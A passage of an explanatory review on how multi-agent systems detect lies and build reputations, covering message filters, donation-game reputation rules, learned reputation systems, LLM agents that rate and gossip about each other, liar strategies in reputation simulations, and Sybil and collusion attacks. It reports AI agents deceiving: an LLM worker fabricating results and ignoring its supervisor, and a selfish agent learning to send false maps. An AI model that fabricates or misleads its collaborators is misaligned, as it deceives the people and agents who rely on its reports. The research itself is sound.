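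The supervisor assigns a trust score because the prompt requires one, and it never has to decide whether a check is worth making. Its disapproval also had little effect. In the cases Xu and colleagues examined closely, the worker often ignored the supervisor's feedback and fabricated more. A low score would matter more if the supervisor could use it to assign the worker fewer tasks.

### Filters that judge messages

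An agent that can't visit the river or pay to see the answer can still judge whether a message makes sense. Designers have built filters that do this for agents trained with reinforcement learning.

Piazza and Behzadan built an early one for the grid-covering game in which Blumenkamp and Prorok's selfish agent learned to send false maps. Their agents share what they observe in readable form instead of a learned code. The receiver imagines being in the situation the sender describes, works out what it would do there, and compares this with what the sender actually does. If a teammate reports fresh squares to its left and none to its right, then turns right, something is wrong. More precisely, the receiver uses its own trained estimates of value to calculate

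gap = V(s, best action) − V(s, observed action),

where s is the situation the sender claims to be in. A gap below a set threshold counts as consistent. Every agent starts out fully trusted, and its trust score rises or falls as consistent and inconsistent actions accumulate.

Piazza and Behzadan compared this with a filter that rejects messages that look statistically unusual. The two performed about equally well at first. When the honest agents retrained and their messages changed, the statistical filter began rejecting honest messages too, while the filter based on actions kept working. But the action-based filter misclassified honest teammates as untrustworthy more often than it misclassified the selfish one as trustworthy. It also works only if the receiver knows how an honest sender would act, which is easy here because all the honest agents share the same policy. A liar might get past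 it by acting as if its lies were true, but would then have to give up some of the squares it was lying to protect.

A newer filter compares messages with each other instead of with actions. *Retrofitting Multi-Agent Systems for Harsh Communication Environments via Latent Dynamics Prediction* (Hu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) adds a module called Herald to teams that fight battles in the video game StarCraft II. Most messages never arrive, and an attacker replaces some of those that should have arrived. Each message has 33 fields describing the sender's internal state and last action.

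Herald first predicts what a teammate's next message should contain, based on earlier messages and the receiver's own situation. If the prediction gave probability q to the value that arrives, the surprise is −log q. The surprise is about 0.1 for a value given a 90% probability and 4.6 for one given 1%. A true message can be surprising if the prediction was little more than a guess, so Herald also measures how uncertain the prediction was. It then compares the message with what other teammates have just sent, giving less weight to teammates whose own messages look doubtful. If the final score is below 0.5, Herald discards the message and uses its own prediction.

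Hu and colleagues trained Herald to check messages using examples labelled as genuine or manipulated, so none of this checking emerged on its own. They trained a separate version of the verifier for each type of attack. Some attacks changed message fields at random, some resent old messages, and some used inside knowledge of the receiver to choose the most damaging changes. The verifiers still worked when manipulation was more frequent than in training and when attackers controlled several teammates. But a real team would not know in advance which version it needed. The attackers also followed fixed rules and never learned to evade the verifier, so these tests leave out the mutual adaptation that makes strategies cycle in the inspection game.

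Filtering sometimes made a team win less often. On the map where Hu and colleagues tested attacks, the team won 52.5% of its battles when 90% of messages were lost and there was no attacker. When an attacker sent extra messages with only 10 of the 33 fields changed, a team that accepted everything could win more often than one that filtered, and even more often than with no attack. The other 23 fields were still true, and the agents had little other information. In the inspection game, a listener loses nothing by rejecting a detected lie because the lie is worthless to it, but a partly false message can still be more useful than no message.

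## How reputations form without a central authority

In Han and colleagues' model, trusting cooperators check a partner less often once it has proved reliable. This strategy only works for agents that keep meeting the same partner. In a large group, most encounters are with strangers, but an agent can still avoid cheats if others tell it who has cheated them.

In indirect reciprocity, one agent helps another and later receives help from a third that has heard about the good deed. An agent forms its image of another from their direct dealings, while the other's reputation circulates among agents that witnessed nothing. A forager that robs one neighbour and treats the others fairly has a bad image with its victim and a good reputation everywhere else. Many simulations remove this distinction by storing one public score per agent.

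### The donation game

The standard model is the donation game. When two agents meet, one is the donor and can give up an amount c so that the other, the recipient, gains a larger amount b. If c is 1, b is 3 and every agent helps, each gains a net 2 over one turn as donor and one as recipient. But a donor gains nothing when it helps, and it may never meet that recipient again.

Suppose that donors help everyone except known cheats, and let q be the chance that a donor knows the recipient's record. An agent that helps gets b − c over its two turns. A cheat pays nothing and still receives help from donors that don't know its record, which is worth (1 − q)b on average. Helping pays better when

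b − c > (1 − q)b, or equivalently q > c / b.

In the example, helpers do better than cheats only if q exceeds one third. A helper gets 2, while a cheat gets 1.5 if donors know its record half the time and 2.25 if they know it a quarter of the time. The general condition, qb > c, has the same form as Hamilton's rule, with the probability of knowing a partner's record in place of relatedness.

The calculation assumes that records are accurate, so false gossip or a cheat's new identity would weaken the result. It also assumes that nearly everyone else already helps agents in good standing. It shows when reputation can sustain helping but not how helping starts, because a good reputation brings no benefit where nobody helps.

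### Why refusing a cheat must not count as cheating

An assessment rule determines how an observed action changes an agent's reputation. The simplest, image scoring, considers only whether the donor helped. Other rules also consider the reputation of the agent who asked for help. If reputations can only be good or bad, such a rule has to cover four cases, because the donor can help or refuse an agent with either reputation. This allows 16 different rules. *Bottom-Up Reputation Promotes Cooperation with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ren, Li and colleagues, 2025) defines four of the best known. The table shows the reputation a donor gets under each.

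| Rule | Helps a good agent | Refuses a good agent | Helps a bad agent | Refuses a bad agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image scoring | Good | Bad | Good | Bad |
| Simple standing | Good | Bad | Good | Good |
| Stern judging | Good | Bad | Bad | Good |
| Shunning | Good | Bad | Bad | Bad |

Under image scoring, a donor that refuses to help a cheat saves 1 but gets a bad reputation. At its next turn as recipient, it loses 3 if the donor knows its record, which happens with probability q. The expected loss, 3q, exceeds 1 exactly when q is above one third. So whenever reputation is informative enough to sustain helping, a donor does better by helping the cheat too, and if all donors do this, agents gain by cheating. If some donors refuse cheats anyway, others will refuse to help those donors, and bad reputations will spread to agents that never cheated anyone.

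Under the simple standing and stern judging rules, a donor can refuse to help an agent with a bad reputation and keep its own good one. Stern judging also gives a bad reputation to any donor that helps such an agent. Under shunning, a donor that meets an agent with a bad reputation gets a bad reputation itself, whether or not it helps.

*Learning to Cooperate with Emergent Reputation via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Song, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes the "leading eight" as the culmination of this research. Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa found these rules to be evolutionarily stable, meaning that agents with other strategies cannot invade a population that follows them. They also take the donor's own reputation into account. The rules differ in several cases, but under all of them a good donor that refuses to help a bad recipient remains good. Simple standing and stern judging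 are among the eight, while image scoring and shunning are not.

Excusing justified refusals works only if agents agree about who is bad. Suppose A has seen C cheat and refuses to help it. If B thinks C is honest, B sees A refuse a good agent and lowers A's reputation. Under image scoring, B needs to know only what A did, not C's reputation. Ren, Li and colleagues point out that standard theory avoids such disagreements by assuming that everyone shares the same record.

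### Agents that learn under a fixed rule

In the design that leaves least to learning, the program applies a fixed assessment rule and the agents learn only how to act. *Cooperation and Reputation Dynamics with Reinforcement Learning* (Anastassacos, García and colleagues, 2021) mostly uses this design, although in one version agents also learned to assign reputations. *Emergent Cooperation under Uncertain Incentive Alignment* (Orzan, Acar and colleagues, 2024) summarises the 2021 paper's main result, which is that reputation alone did not lead simple learners to cooperate. They cooperated when the researchers either added "steering agents", which already followed the rule and didn't learn, or gave the learners an extra reward based on how well they would do against a copy of themselves.

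Both additions help with the problem of getting started. Steering agents make a good reputation valuable from the first round. The extra reward changes the game itself. It comes from an imagined game in which an agent plays its own copy, so both help or both refuse, and neither can exploit the other. The extra reward therefore supplies much of the motive to help that reputation was supposed to provide.

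Reputation can be enough for cooperation in a milder dilemma. In one of Orzan and colleagues' games, an agent that cooperates loses 1 and its partner gains 3, as in the example above. Simple learners under stern judging reached stable cooperation in this game without steering agents. Orzan and colleagues attribute the difference from the earlier result to the smaller gap between the payoffs for mutual cooperation and mutual defection.

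A rule can also sustain cooperation on unequal terms. Smit and Santos (2024), in *Fairness and Cooperation between Independent Reinforcement Learners through Indirect Reciprocity*, found that stern judging kept cooperation high and fair among learning agents, while other rules for judging dealings within and between groups could lead to unfair outcomes. Their longer paper, *Learning Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games with Indirect Reciprocity* (2024), found that fewer rules led learning agents to fair cooperation than a mathematical analysis suggested. A defecting majority also led the minority to defect, but not the other way round.

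### Reputation that scales reward

Ren, Li and colleagues let agents learn the assessments too, but built in a reason to care about them. Their method, Learning with Reputation Reward (LR2), places 400 agents on a grid. At each step, an agent either cooperates with all four of its neighbours or defects against all four. The neighbours then rate it between 0 and 1, and its reputation P is a running average of these ratings. The agent learns from the reward

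r = βr₀ + (1 − β)P r₀,

where r₀ is its payoff from the game. If β is 0.6, an agent with a perfect reputation keeps its whole payoff and one with the worst reputation keeps 60%.

In most of the tests, two cooperators get 1 each, and a defector gets T from a cooperator. With T = 1.3, a defector with four cooperating neighbours earns 5.2, while a cooperator in the same position earns 4. The neighbours set each agent's reputation, and the training program reduces rewards more for agents with lower reputations. If the defector's reputation is 0 and the cooperator's is 0.75, their rewards become 3.12 and 3.6, so the cooperator gets more even if no one refuses to help the defector.

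Each agent learns to give others whatever ratings make its neighbours' behaviour more profitable for it. A penalty also discourages it from rating a neighbour differently from how other agents do. Updates to its ratings account for how those ratings change what its neighbours learn. A similar advantage helped Blumenkamp and Prorok's selfish agent find its false messages.

By the end of training, defectors had reputations below 0.1, while cooperators had reputations of about 0.75 even under strong temptation to defect. In a mild prisoner's dilemma (T = 1.1), cooperation reached 100% with LR2 and 95% when agents could see reputations but weren't rewarded based on them. In a harsher one (T = 1.3), cooperation was still 98% with LR2 but fell to 0% without reputation-based rewards. Agents without reputations never cooperated in either game.

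Ren, Li and colleagues' figures don't fully support their conclusion that LR2 consistently outperforms fixed rules. The table gives the share of cooperative choices.

| Temptation T | LR2, β = 0.6 | LR2, β = 0.5 | Image scoring | Simple standing | Shunning | Stern judging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.30 | 0.82 | 0.98 | 0.80 | 0.52 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| 1.33 | 0.55 | 0.98 | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
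| 1.35 | 0.33 | 0.98 | 0.28 | 0.42 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 1.37 | 0.15 | 0.92 | 0.11 | 0.37 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

At β = 0.6, the value used in most of the robustness tests, LR2 did barely better than image scoring, and simple standing did better than LR2 in the two hardest games. LR2 clearly does best when reputation has more weight (β = 0.5), but a fixed rule might also benefit from the extra weight.

Stern judging's failure is surprising, given its success elsewhere. A likely reason is that agents on this grid can't help one neighbour and refuse another. If two neighbours are good and two are bad, an agent earns as much approval for refusing all four as for helping all four, because stern judging rewards both helping the good and refusing the bad. Reputation then gives the agent no reason to prefer either action.

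LR2 also depends on nearly everyone caring about reputation. At T = 1.3 and β = 0.6, cooperation fell from 82% to 35% when 10% of the agents valued only their payoffs, and to zero when 30% did. Cooperation nearly vanished when each agent had eight neighbours instead of four.

*Emergence of cooperation* (2026) proposes a model in which reputation determines how much weight an agent gives to different sources of information while it learns. In the model, this promotes cooperation without directly rewarding cooperative acts.

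### Assessments learned together with behaviour

Song and colleagues' method, COOPER (Cooperation with Emergent Reputation), leaves the most to learning. No rule defines good conduct, and reputation doesn't scale anyone's reward. Each of ten agents keeps a list of ratings between −1 and 1, one for every agent including itself, and all ratings start at 0. A network of links determines whose lists an agent can read. Each step has three stages:

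1. **Gossip.** An agent reads its neighbours' lists, and a small neural network, ψ, combines them with its own.
2. **Action.** The program pairs agents at random. A policy, π, chooses whether to cooperate, based on the updated rating of the partner and an estimate of the agent's own reputation.
3. **Assessment.** Another network, φ, adjusts the partner's rating in light of the last two interactions between the pair. Neighbours can read the result at the next step.

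The design has one network for an agent's own experience and another for what it hears from others. The results of both go into a single rating, so a neighbour that reads the rating can't tell first-hand knowledge from hearsay.

Training reduces a loss with three terms:

L = L_env + λ₁L_conf + λ₂L_ent.

The first term carries the reward from the game:

L_env = E[ Σ −A log π(a | o, φ(ψ(ξ, ξₙ), H)) ].

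Here A measures how much better than expected things turned out after action a, o is what the agent observes, ξ is its own ratings, ξₙ is its neighbours' ratings, and H is its recent history with the partner. Reducing this term makes profitable actions more likely. Because the policy depends on ratings produced by ψ and φ, the correction passes back through both networks and changes how the agent rates others, but the term does not require the agent to rate cooperators highly.

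The second term is the squared distance between the ratings that ψ produces and the average of the neighbours' ratings, so it pulls the agent's ratings towards the local consensus. The third term keeps the agent's choices varied so that it continues to explore.

Song and colleagues say that COOPER learns "entirely from environment rewards". The training term that favours consensus isn't a reward from the environment, so the claim can be true only if that term's weight, λ₁, is 0. According to an appendix, λ₁ is 0 when all the agents are learners and 0.5 when one learner joins a group with fixed rules. The claim holds for the first kind of experiment, apart from the exploration term, which doesn't affect what ratings mean. In the second kind, training directly pushed the learner to agree with neighbours that already had a rule. In both, the designers supplied the ratings and the channel for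 sharing them, and made the gossip honest.

#### One learner among agents with fixed rules

The fixed agents raised a partner's rating by 0.25 when it cooperated and lowered it by 0.25 when it defected. In one test, nine of them defected against any partner rated 0.5 or below. On their own, such agents never start to cooperate, because everyone begins at 0 and each defection lowers the defector's rating. The learner, COOPER, cooperated until its rating rose above 0.5 and its partners began to cooperate with it. This raised the partners' ratings, so they began to cooperate with each other too. The group earned more with COOPER than with any of the baseline learners.

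This shows that a learner can discover what an existing reputation system rewards and start cooperation that the system alone would not produce. But the learner didn't necessarily become generous. In a mixed group, it cooperated slightly less with two agents that cooperated regardless of its reputation. Song and colleagues think it exploited them only a little because news of constant defection would have reached the other agents.

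#### Ten learners together

Song and colleagues compared COOPER with LR2 and PPO in a game where all ten agents learned from scratch. PPO is a standard learning algorithm, and it received the same information, including the ratings. Helping lowered the helper's reward by 0.1 and raised the recipient's by 0.5. PPO agents ended up defecting, and COOPER agents cooperated more than LR2 agents. Song and colleagues chose this mild game because LR2 struggles in harsher ones, which they attribute to its reward formula. The formula magnifies both gains and losses for agents with good reputations, so being exploited hurts them most.

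In most other tests, a donor gave up 0.3 to help. By the earlier formula, it would then need to know its partner's record more than 60% of the time, compared with 20% in the mild game. The following results come from scale-free networks, in which a few hubs have many links and most agents have few.

| Set-up | Share of cooperative choices |
|---|---|
| 10 agents, ratings start at 0 | 0.726 |
| 10 agents, ratings start at −1 | 0.56 |
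| 10 agents, ratings start at random | 0.48 |
| 10 agents, ratings start at 1 | 0.38 |
| 30 agents, ratings start at 0 | 0.398 |
| 60 agents, ratings start at 0 | 0.336 |

Cooperation depended heavily on the starting ratings, which the designers chose. It was also much lower in larger groups given the same amount of training. Song and colleagues suspect this is because gossip has further to travel. In *Reputation As a New Route to Cooperation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Chiva Gil likewise identifies large and diverse populations as a basic challenge for this field.

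Cooperation dropped substantially without gossip, and it never developed without the network that learns from direct experience, presumably because the agents then had nothing reliable to gossip about.

Oddly, agents in a fully connected group lowered a partner's rating by about 1 after cooperating with it and raised the rating by about 1 after defecting. They cooperated with partners rated above −0.3 and defected against those rated below −0.6. If two such agents play repeatedly, both cooperate in the first round and earn 0.2 each, both defect in the second and earn nothing, and then the cycle repeats. They average 0.1 per round, half of what they would earn by always cooperating.

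Song and colleagues call this pattern stable because an agent that breaks it loses. But in their worked example, the agent gains 0.5 by defecting in the first round and loses 0.3 in the second when its partner defects. Its total of 0.2 is the same as it would have earned by following the pattern. They consider only this one deviation, and an agent that cheats more persistently does much better. As they state the rule, an agent's rating of its partner depends only on the agent's own moves. A partner that always defects therefore still receives help every other round and averages 0.25 per round, two and a half times what it would get by following the norm.

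The trained networks also take in the partner's moves and gossip, so they probably offer more protection than this simplified rule. Otherwise, agents that were free to learn should have learned to always defect. But the rule describes turn-taking, with no record of who has behaved well. Agents with few links in the scale-free networks followed a more cooperative pattern, but they too always cooperated after a partner had defected. Under the leading eight, agents generally defect in that situation. COOPER is good evidence that useful ratings can develop without a fixed rule, but weaker evidence that agents will invent reputation as people understand it.

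### Language models that rate each other

Language models can already describe a good reputation, so the question is whether they use the concept when they act. In *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs*, Ren, Fu and colleagues (2025) built RepuNet, a system for 20 agents. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini ran the agents in the main experiments. The prompts described ten agents as self-interested and ten as altruistic.

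After two agents interact, each briefly describes the other in writing and gives it a score from −1 to 1, then does the same for itself. An agent can then gossip to a listener it chooses. The listener summarises the gossip and rates its credibility, taking into account the gossiper's reputation and how much earlier gossip proved unreliable. It then updates its own assessment of the third party. There is no shared score, so each agent has its own opinion of the others, and hearsay reaches it only through messages.

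These opinions determine who deals with whom. After an encounter, each agent decides whether to keep the other as a possible future partner. Gossip can also lead an agent to drop a possible partner, but not to add one it has never met.

Ren, Fu and colleagues tested the system in a prisoner's dilemma, a voluntary electricity-saving scheme, and an investment game in which a trustee promises to share the proceeds but can break that promise. The table shows the rates of cooperation, participation and successful investment over the last five rounds, averaged over five runs.

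| Version | Prisoner's dilemma | Electricity scheme | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.98 |
| No gossip | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.96 |
| Gossip, but no reputation scores | 0.46 | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| Neither | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.17 |

Two other models gave similar results in the prisoner's dilemma. Cooperation rose from 10% without the system to 95% with it for Qwen3 plus, and from 25% to 95% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. In the full system, cooperative agents formed dense clusters and left defectors with few links.

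The effect is large, but gossip accounts for only two to four percentage points of it once agents have their own scores. Agents mostly needed an opinion of partners they had already met and the chance to avoid the bad ones. The experiment therefore supports direct experience and partner choice much more strongly than indirect reciprocity. Gossip might matter more in a population too large for agents to know each other.

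Some of the effect may come from self-assessment rather than reputation. Agents are instructed to judge each other on trustworthiness, competence and "pro-sociality", defined as an inclination to help and cooperate. They are also instructed to assess themselves on these traits after every interaction. This amounts to a regular reminder to cooperate, which might increase cooperation even if no other agent could see the result. The experiment has no version with ratings of others but without self-assessment, so it can't separate the two effects.

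About 90% of the gossip in the electricity scheme was positive, which Ren, Fu and colleagues contrast with human gossip. But most agents took part in the scheme, so most of the news they had to share was good. The prompt also presents gossip as "constructive", which may discourage complaints.

Accurate information about others doesn't always change how agents behave by much. In Bhandary and colleagues' sustainability game, a record of neighbours' truthfulness hardly changed the overall rate of false declarations. RepuNet's agents, by contrast, could refuse to deal with anyone who had a bad record.

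### When agents don't know whether their interests align

An agent that refuses to help may be selfish, or it may have judged that helping would do no good. Orzan and colleagues studied this problem with pairs of agents drawn from a group of ten. Each agent has four coins and either contributes them all to a pool or keeps them. The program multiplies the pool by f and splits it equally. When f is below 1, contributing wastes money. Between 1 and 2, the game is a social dilemma. Above 2, contributing is best for both the agent and its partner.

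During training, f varied from 0.5 to 3.5. In one condition, the agents saw its true value. In another, each agent saw the value plus random noise with a standard deviation of 2. If the true value is 1.5, an agent in the noisy condition sees a number above 2 about 40% of the time and may think contributing is in its own interest. If the true value is 3.5, it sees a number below 2 about 23% of the time. The table shows how often agents contributed, averaged over 20 runs.

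| True f | f known | f uncertain | Uncertain, with reputation | Uncertain, with reputation and self-play reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.22 | 0.30 |
| 1.5 | 0.78 | 0.16 | 0.33 | 0.49 |
| 3.5 | 0.98 | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.83 |

Uncertainty reduced contributions most in the social dilemma, from 78% to 16%. Contributions fell by more than half even at f = 3.5, where agents have no conflict of interest. Reputation under stern judging recovered part of the loss, and rewarding agents for doing well against copies of themselves recovered more. Both also seemed to raise contributions at f = 0.5, where contributing wastes money, although the increase from reputation alone was not statistically significant. Reputation may therefore make agents more inclined to contribute in general, as well as better at telling when they should.

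Steering agents raised contributions further. When they made up 90% of the group, agents contributed 98% of the time at f = 1.5, but also 45% of the time at f = 0.5. These averages cover both players in each game, including any steering agents, so they largely reflect the steering agents' programmed behaviour.

The reputation system in this experiment also judged each action using the true value of f, which the agents did not know, and left reputations unchanged when f was below 1. If agents had to judge each other from their own noisy observations, they could easily mistake a partner's honest misjudgement for cheating.

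## How reputations are manipulated

In most systems described so far, designers protected reputations from lies. Song and colleagues' agents always passed on their true ratings, and in Orzan and colleagues' games the program kept the scores. Once agents can lie about each other, an agent may gain more by influencing what others say about it than by behaving well.

### A game made of gossip

*A Reputation Game Simulation* (Enßlin, Kainz and Bœhm, 2022) models agents that only talk about each other's honesty. They have no food to gather and compete for reputation instead. Each agent has a fixed honesty, the share of its statements that express its real opinion. It doesn't know its own honesty at first and has to learn it, along with everyone else's.

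In each round, every agent starts one conversation by picking a partner and a topic. The topic is always the honesty of some agent, who can be either of the two speakers. Both speakers make a statement on the topic, then update their opinions.

An agent stores its opinion of another as two numbers, μ and λ, which are roughly the honest and dishonest statements it thinks the other has made. Its estimate of the other's honesty is

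(μ + 1) / (μ + λ + 2),

or 0.5 for a stranger and 0.67 after three honest statements and one lie. An honest speaker passes on its own two numbers. A liar starts from what it thinks the listener already believes, then shifts this upwards if the topic is itself or a friend and downwards if it is an enemy. Friends are agents that have recently spoken of it more favourably than most.

The listener then calculates the probability that the message is honest:

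y = Rh / (Rh + 1 − h).

Here h is the speaker's estimated honesty, and R is how many times as likely the evidence is if the speaker is honest than if the speaker is lying. If h is 0.8 but the evidence is three times as likely to come from a liar (R = 1/3), y is 57%, and the listener gives the message roughly that much weight.

Listeners use several clues to judge whether a speaker is honest. One lie in ten comes with a "blush" that reveals the lie. If a speaker describes itself as less honest than the listener thought, the listener treats this as a confession and believes it. Most agents distrust surprising messages, measuring surprise against the median of the last ten messages they received. "Smart" agents also compare the message with what the speaker seems to believe and with the lie the speaker would be likely to tell.

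Limited memory makes these agents easier to mislead. Suppose B tells A that C is a liar. Either B is honest and C is a liar, or B is lying and C may be honest. A can't store this link between B's honesty and C's because it has room for only one simple probability curve for each. After each conversation, it keeps the curves that lose the least information. A also can't fully track where opinions come from, so it may mistake its own claim, repeated by another agent, for independent confirmation.

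### What the liars achieved

Enßlin and colleagues tested each strategy in 100 runs with three agents. Two were ordinary agents, honest 97% and 80% of the time. The third, the least honest, used the strategy under test. Every strategy in the table except the ordinary one includes constant lying and smart lie detection.

| Strategy | What the agent does | Its average reputation | Chance of a reputation above 0.95 |
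|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Is honest 14% of the time, with random partners and topics | 0.20 | Practically none |
| Constant lying | Lies in every statement | 0.40 | Baseline |
| Flattery | Praises its partners to their faces, and prefers partners with poor reputations | Above 0.45 | Nearly 5 times baseline |
| Self-praise | Talks mostly about itself, to the agents with the best reputations | 0.40 | 10 times baseline |
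| Aggression | Runs down its enemies to the agents with the best reputations, and never blushes | 0.45 | Practically none |

Constant lying doubled the agent's reputation because it stopped the agent from sharing its honest opinion of itself. An ordinary liar sometimes shares that opinion, which is low, and listeners believe it. An agent that always lies can reveal its dishonesty only by blushing, which it does on one lie in ten.

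Flattery works by making friends, who then lie in the flatterer's favour. Partners with poor reputations are useful because they tend to lie more often. The results of self-praise varied widely. In about half the runs, opinions settled early and the agent never gained a high reputation, while in about a tenth it came to be seen as almost perfectly honest. An aggressive agent often ended up ahead of the others because it had ruined their reputations.

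*Manipulative communication in humans and machines*, from the Max Planck Institute for Astrophysics, describes flattery as reliably successful, which holds for groups of three. In groups of four and five, however, aggression produced a higher average reputation than flattery, and all the special strategies gained less. Each strategy also combines several traits. The aggressive agent, for example, cannot blush, which would help any liar, so its results can't be attributed to aggression alone.

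Enßlin and colleagues programmed every agent's strategy, and only the effect on the group emerged from the simulation. They suggest letting agents learn strategies as future work. Because the simulation is chaotic and many of its rules are improvised, they present the numbers as possible scenarios rather than proof.

### Echoes, self-deception and mutual support

An honest agent can lose its reputation even when nobody is using a special strategy. Among ordinary agents, the one that was honest 97% of the time had an average reputation of about 0.65, and in many runs it was near 0.33. It stated its own opinion while liars adapted theirs to the listener, so it often sounded wrong. Enßlin and colleagues call this the Cassandra syndrome, after the prophet in Greek myth whom nobody believed.

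Opinions could also converge on a wrong value as agents repeated them to each other. In one run, the group became confident that the 80% honest agent was less honest than it was. That agent came to agree, even though it could observe its own statements.

The same process led some liars to deceive themselves. An agent that praises itself to a respected partner later hears the praise back from that partner, whose opinion it trusts. In some runs with the self-praise strategy, the repeated praise outweighed the agent's own count of its lies, and the agent came to believe it was honest.

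To see how lie detection breaks down, Enßlin and colleagues had one agent tell three honest agents 75 times that it was almost perfectly honest. The three couldn't talk to each other. The two that already doubted this agent trusted it even less at first. After five repetitions, however, the large surprises had raised the level of surprise they considered normal, and they began to accept the claim. The most sceptical agent was affected most because the claim differed most from its opinion. The effect faded once the message held nothing new. When the listeners could compare views, two resisted the propaganda, but the third lost their trust and was influenced more than before. When that third agent was smart, all three ended up distrusting the propagandist.

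Liars also seemed to help each other. When Enßlin and colleagues added one or two agents that were honest about a third of the time, the reputations of the dishonest agents tended to rise and fall together. The researchers suggest that liars become friends more easily, and that their exaggerations get everyone used to surprises, so other lies go unnoticed. Either explanation could account for the correlation.

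### Why liars were well informed

In *Information and Agreement in the Reputation Game Simulation*, Kainz, Bœhm and colleagues (2022) enlarged the group to 50 ordinary agents, with honesty levels spread evenly from 0 to 1. Agents could address several others at once and tended to choose partners they knew or liked. In 100 runs of 300 rounds, agents that were honest more than about 35% of the time were generally underrated, and less honest ones were overrated. The most extreme liars had better reputations than agents that were honest 8% of the time, again because they hardly ever confessed.

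Very honest and very dishonest agents knew more about the others' honesty than those in between, and the dishonest ones knew most. Kainz and colleagues attribute this to how agents construct lies. To deceive a listener, a liar has to guess what the listener believes. Very dishonest agents almost never reveal their opinions, so others guess wrong and tell them lies that are easier to detect. Very honest agents get some of the same protection because others often disbelieve them and therefore misjudge what they think.

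Kainz and colleagues also point out that a dishonest agent's peers are, on average, more honest than an honest agent's peers. This can't matter much with 50 agents whose honesty is spread evenly from 0% to 100%, because a complete liar's peers average 51% honesty and a perfectly honest agent's peers average 49%.

Part of the pattern may come from how they measured knowledge. An agent's score is

Σ (estimated honesty − ½)(true honesty − ½),

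summed over all agents, including itself. Knowing its own honesty earns an agent up to 0.25 if it always lies or never does, but nothing if it is honest half the time. The score also rewards exaggeration. Rating a 90% honest agent at 100% earns 0.20, while the correct rating earns 0.16. The result shows that hiding one's opinions can protect against lies, but it is weaker evidence of how much more accurate the liars' opinions were.

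### Abandoning a bad name

All these agents keep their names. An agent that can freely change its name can cheat and then start again under a new one. Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, study how this affects cooperation. Their players meet at random to play a prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs from Han and colleagues' model, where cheating a cooperator earns 2 instead of 1 and leaves the victim with −1. Everyone can see the full record of every name. In each period, a share α of the players leaves and newcomers replace them.

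When names are permanent, players can sustain cooperation by defecting against anyone who broke the rules in the previous period. But if players can change names freely, a player can defect, gain 1 more than by cooperating, and return as a newcomer. To deter this, starting again must reduce a player's payoff by at least as much as defecting raises it. One way to do this is to make newcomers "pay their dues" by cooperating with veterans, who defect against them with probability q.

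A returning cheat that meets a veteran then loses 2q on average, since it gets −1 instead of 1 whenever the veteran defects. It also gives up the extra q that a veteran gains on meeting a newcomer. The cheat remains in the game with probability 1 − α, so dues deter it if

(1 − α)[2(1 − α)q + αq] ≥ 1, or q ≥ 1 / [(1 − α)(2 − α)].

If a tenth of the players leave each period, veterans must defect against newcomers about 58% of the time. Each such defection lowers the newcomer's payoff by 2 and raises the veteran's by only 1, so the group loses overall. The average payoff falls from 1 to 1 − α/(2 − α), where α is the share of players who leave each period. This is about 0.95 when a tenth leave and 0.86 when a quarter leave.

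Friedman and Resnick prove that in a large population where players sometimes make mistakes, no equilibrium does significantly better than one in which newcomers transfer some payoff to veterans as dues. Veterans must do better than newcomers, or they would cheat and return as newcomers, and dues are the least wasteful way to create that gap. Players could instead trust newcomers and all stop cooperating after any defection, but then a single mistake would end cooperation for everyone. Dues also exist outside the model. When people traded cards for the game Magic online, the trader without a reputation had to send a card first.

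An entry fee can replace dues and let newcomers be trusted immediately, but it may shut out honest players. If a tenth of players leave each period, a player expects to earn about 10 over its lifetime. Friedman and Resnick imagine wealthy players who value money a hundredth as much as poor players do. A fee would have to exceed 100 to deter the wealthy players from cheating, and no poor player would pay that.

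### Running many names at once

An agent can also use several names together, which security researchers call a Sybil attack. Suppose nine foragers each rate a thief −1. If the thief creates 20 names that each rate it +1, its average rises from −1 to about 0.38. Distrusting newcomers helps less here, because the thief's names can deal with each other until they look experienced.

Fees make it expensive to hold many names, but honest newcomers pay them too. The alternative is to allow each participant only one trusted name. Friedman and Resnick propose that an intermediary check each person's identity and certify one pseudonym per community. The intermediary can use a cryptographic method called a blind signature to sign the pseudonym without seeing it, like signing a letter through a sealed envelope lined with carbon paper. Other players defect against anyone without a certificate. This system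 also stops cheats from returning under a new name and spares newcomers their dues.

A central body can limit each person to one pseudonym, but it must verify who people are and never certify anyone twice. Ford and Strauss propose giving out pseudonyms at in-person gatherings instead, where each person can get only one. Software agents can't attend, so somebody would have to vouch for each of them, and one person could run many agents unless the rules limited this.

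### Trading false ratings

Even agents with one name each can agree to rate each other highly. The EigenTrust algorithm counters this by giving more weight to ratings from agents that are themselves trusted. Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina designed it to help computers in file-sharing networks avoid others that supply fake files (*The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks*).

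Each peer i subtracts its bad downloads from peer j from its good ones, treats negative results as zero, and divides by its total over all peers. The result, cᵢⱼ, is the share of its trust that i gives to j. Since the shares add up to 1, a peer can't increase its influence by praising a friend a thousand times. The network then repeatedly updates every peer's standing t:

tⱼ ← (1 − a) Σᵢ cᵢⱼtᵢ + apⱼ.

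The sum weights each rating by the rater's reputation. The last term repeatedly returns a share a of all trust to a few peers chosen in advance as trustworthy, divided among them according to p.

Suppose P is such a peer, H is honest, and X and Y are colluders. P and H trust only each other, as do X and Y. If all four start equal and a is 0, the colluders keep half the trust. If a is 0.2, their share shrinks to zero, while P ends with 0.56 and H with 0.44.

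The defence weakens if one colluder does honest work. Suppose X supplies H with good files and H now divides its trust equally between P and X.

| Peer | X serves nobody outside the pair | X serves H well |
|---|---|---|
| P, trusted in advance | 0.56 | 0.29 |
| H, honest | 0.44 | 0.24 |
| X, colluder | 0 | 0.26 |
| Y, colluder that supplies only fakes | 0 | 0.21 |

Y is now almost as trusted as H, although it has never supplied a good file. EigenTrust assumes that peers that provide good files also give honest ratings, but X provides good files and rates Y dishonestly. Kamvar and colleagues consider this kind of attack.

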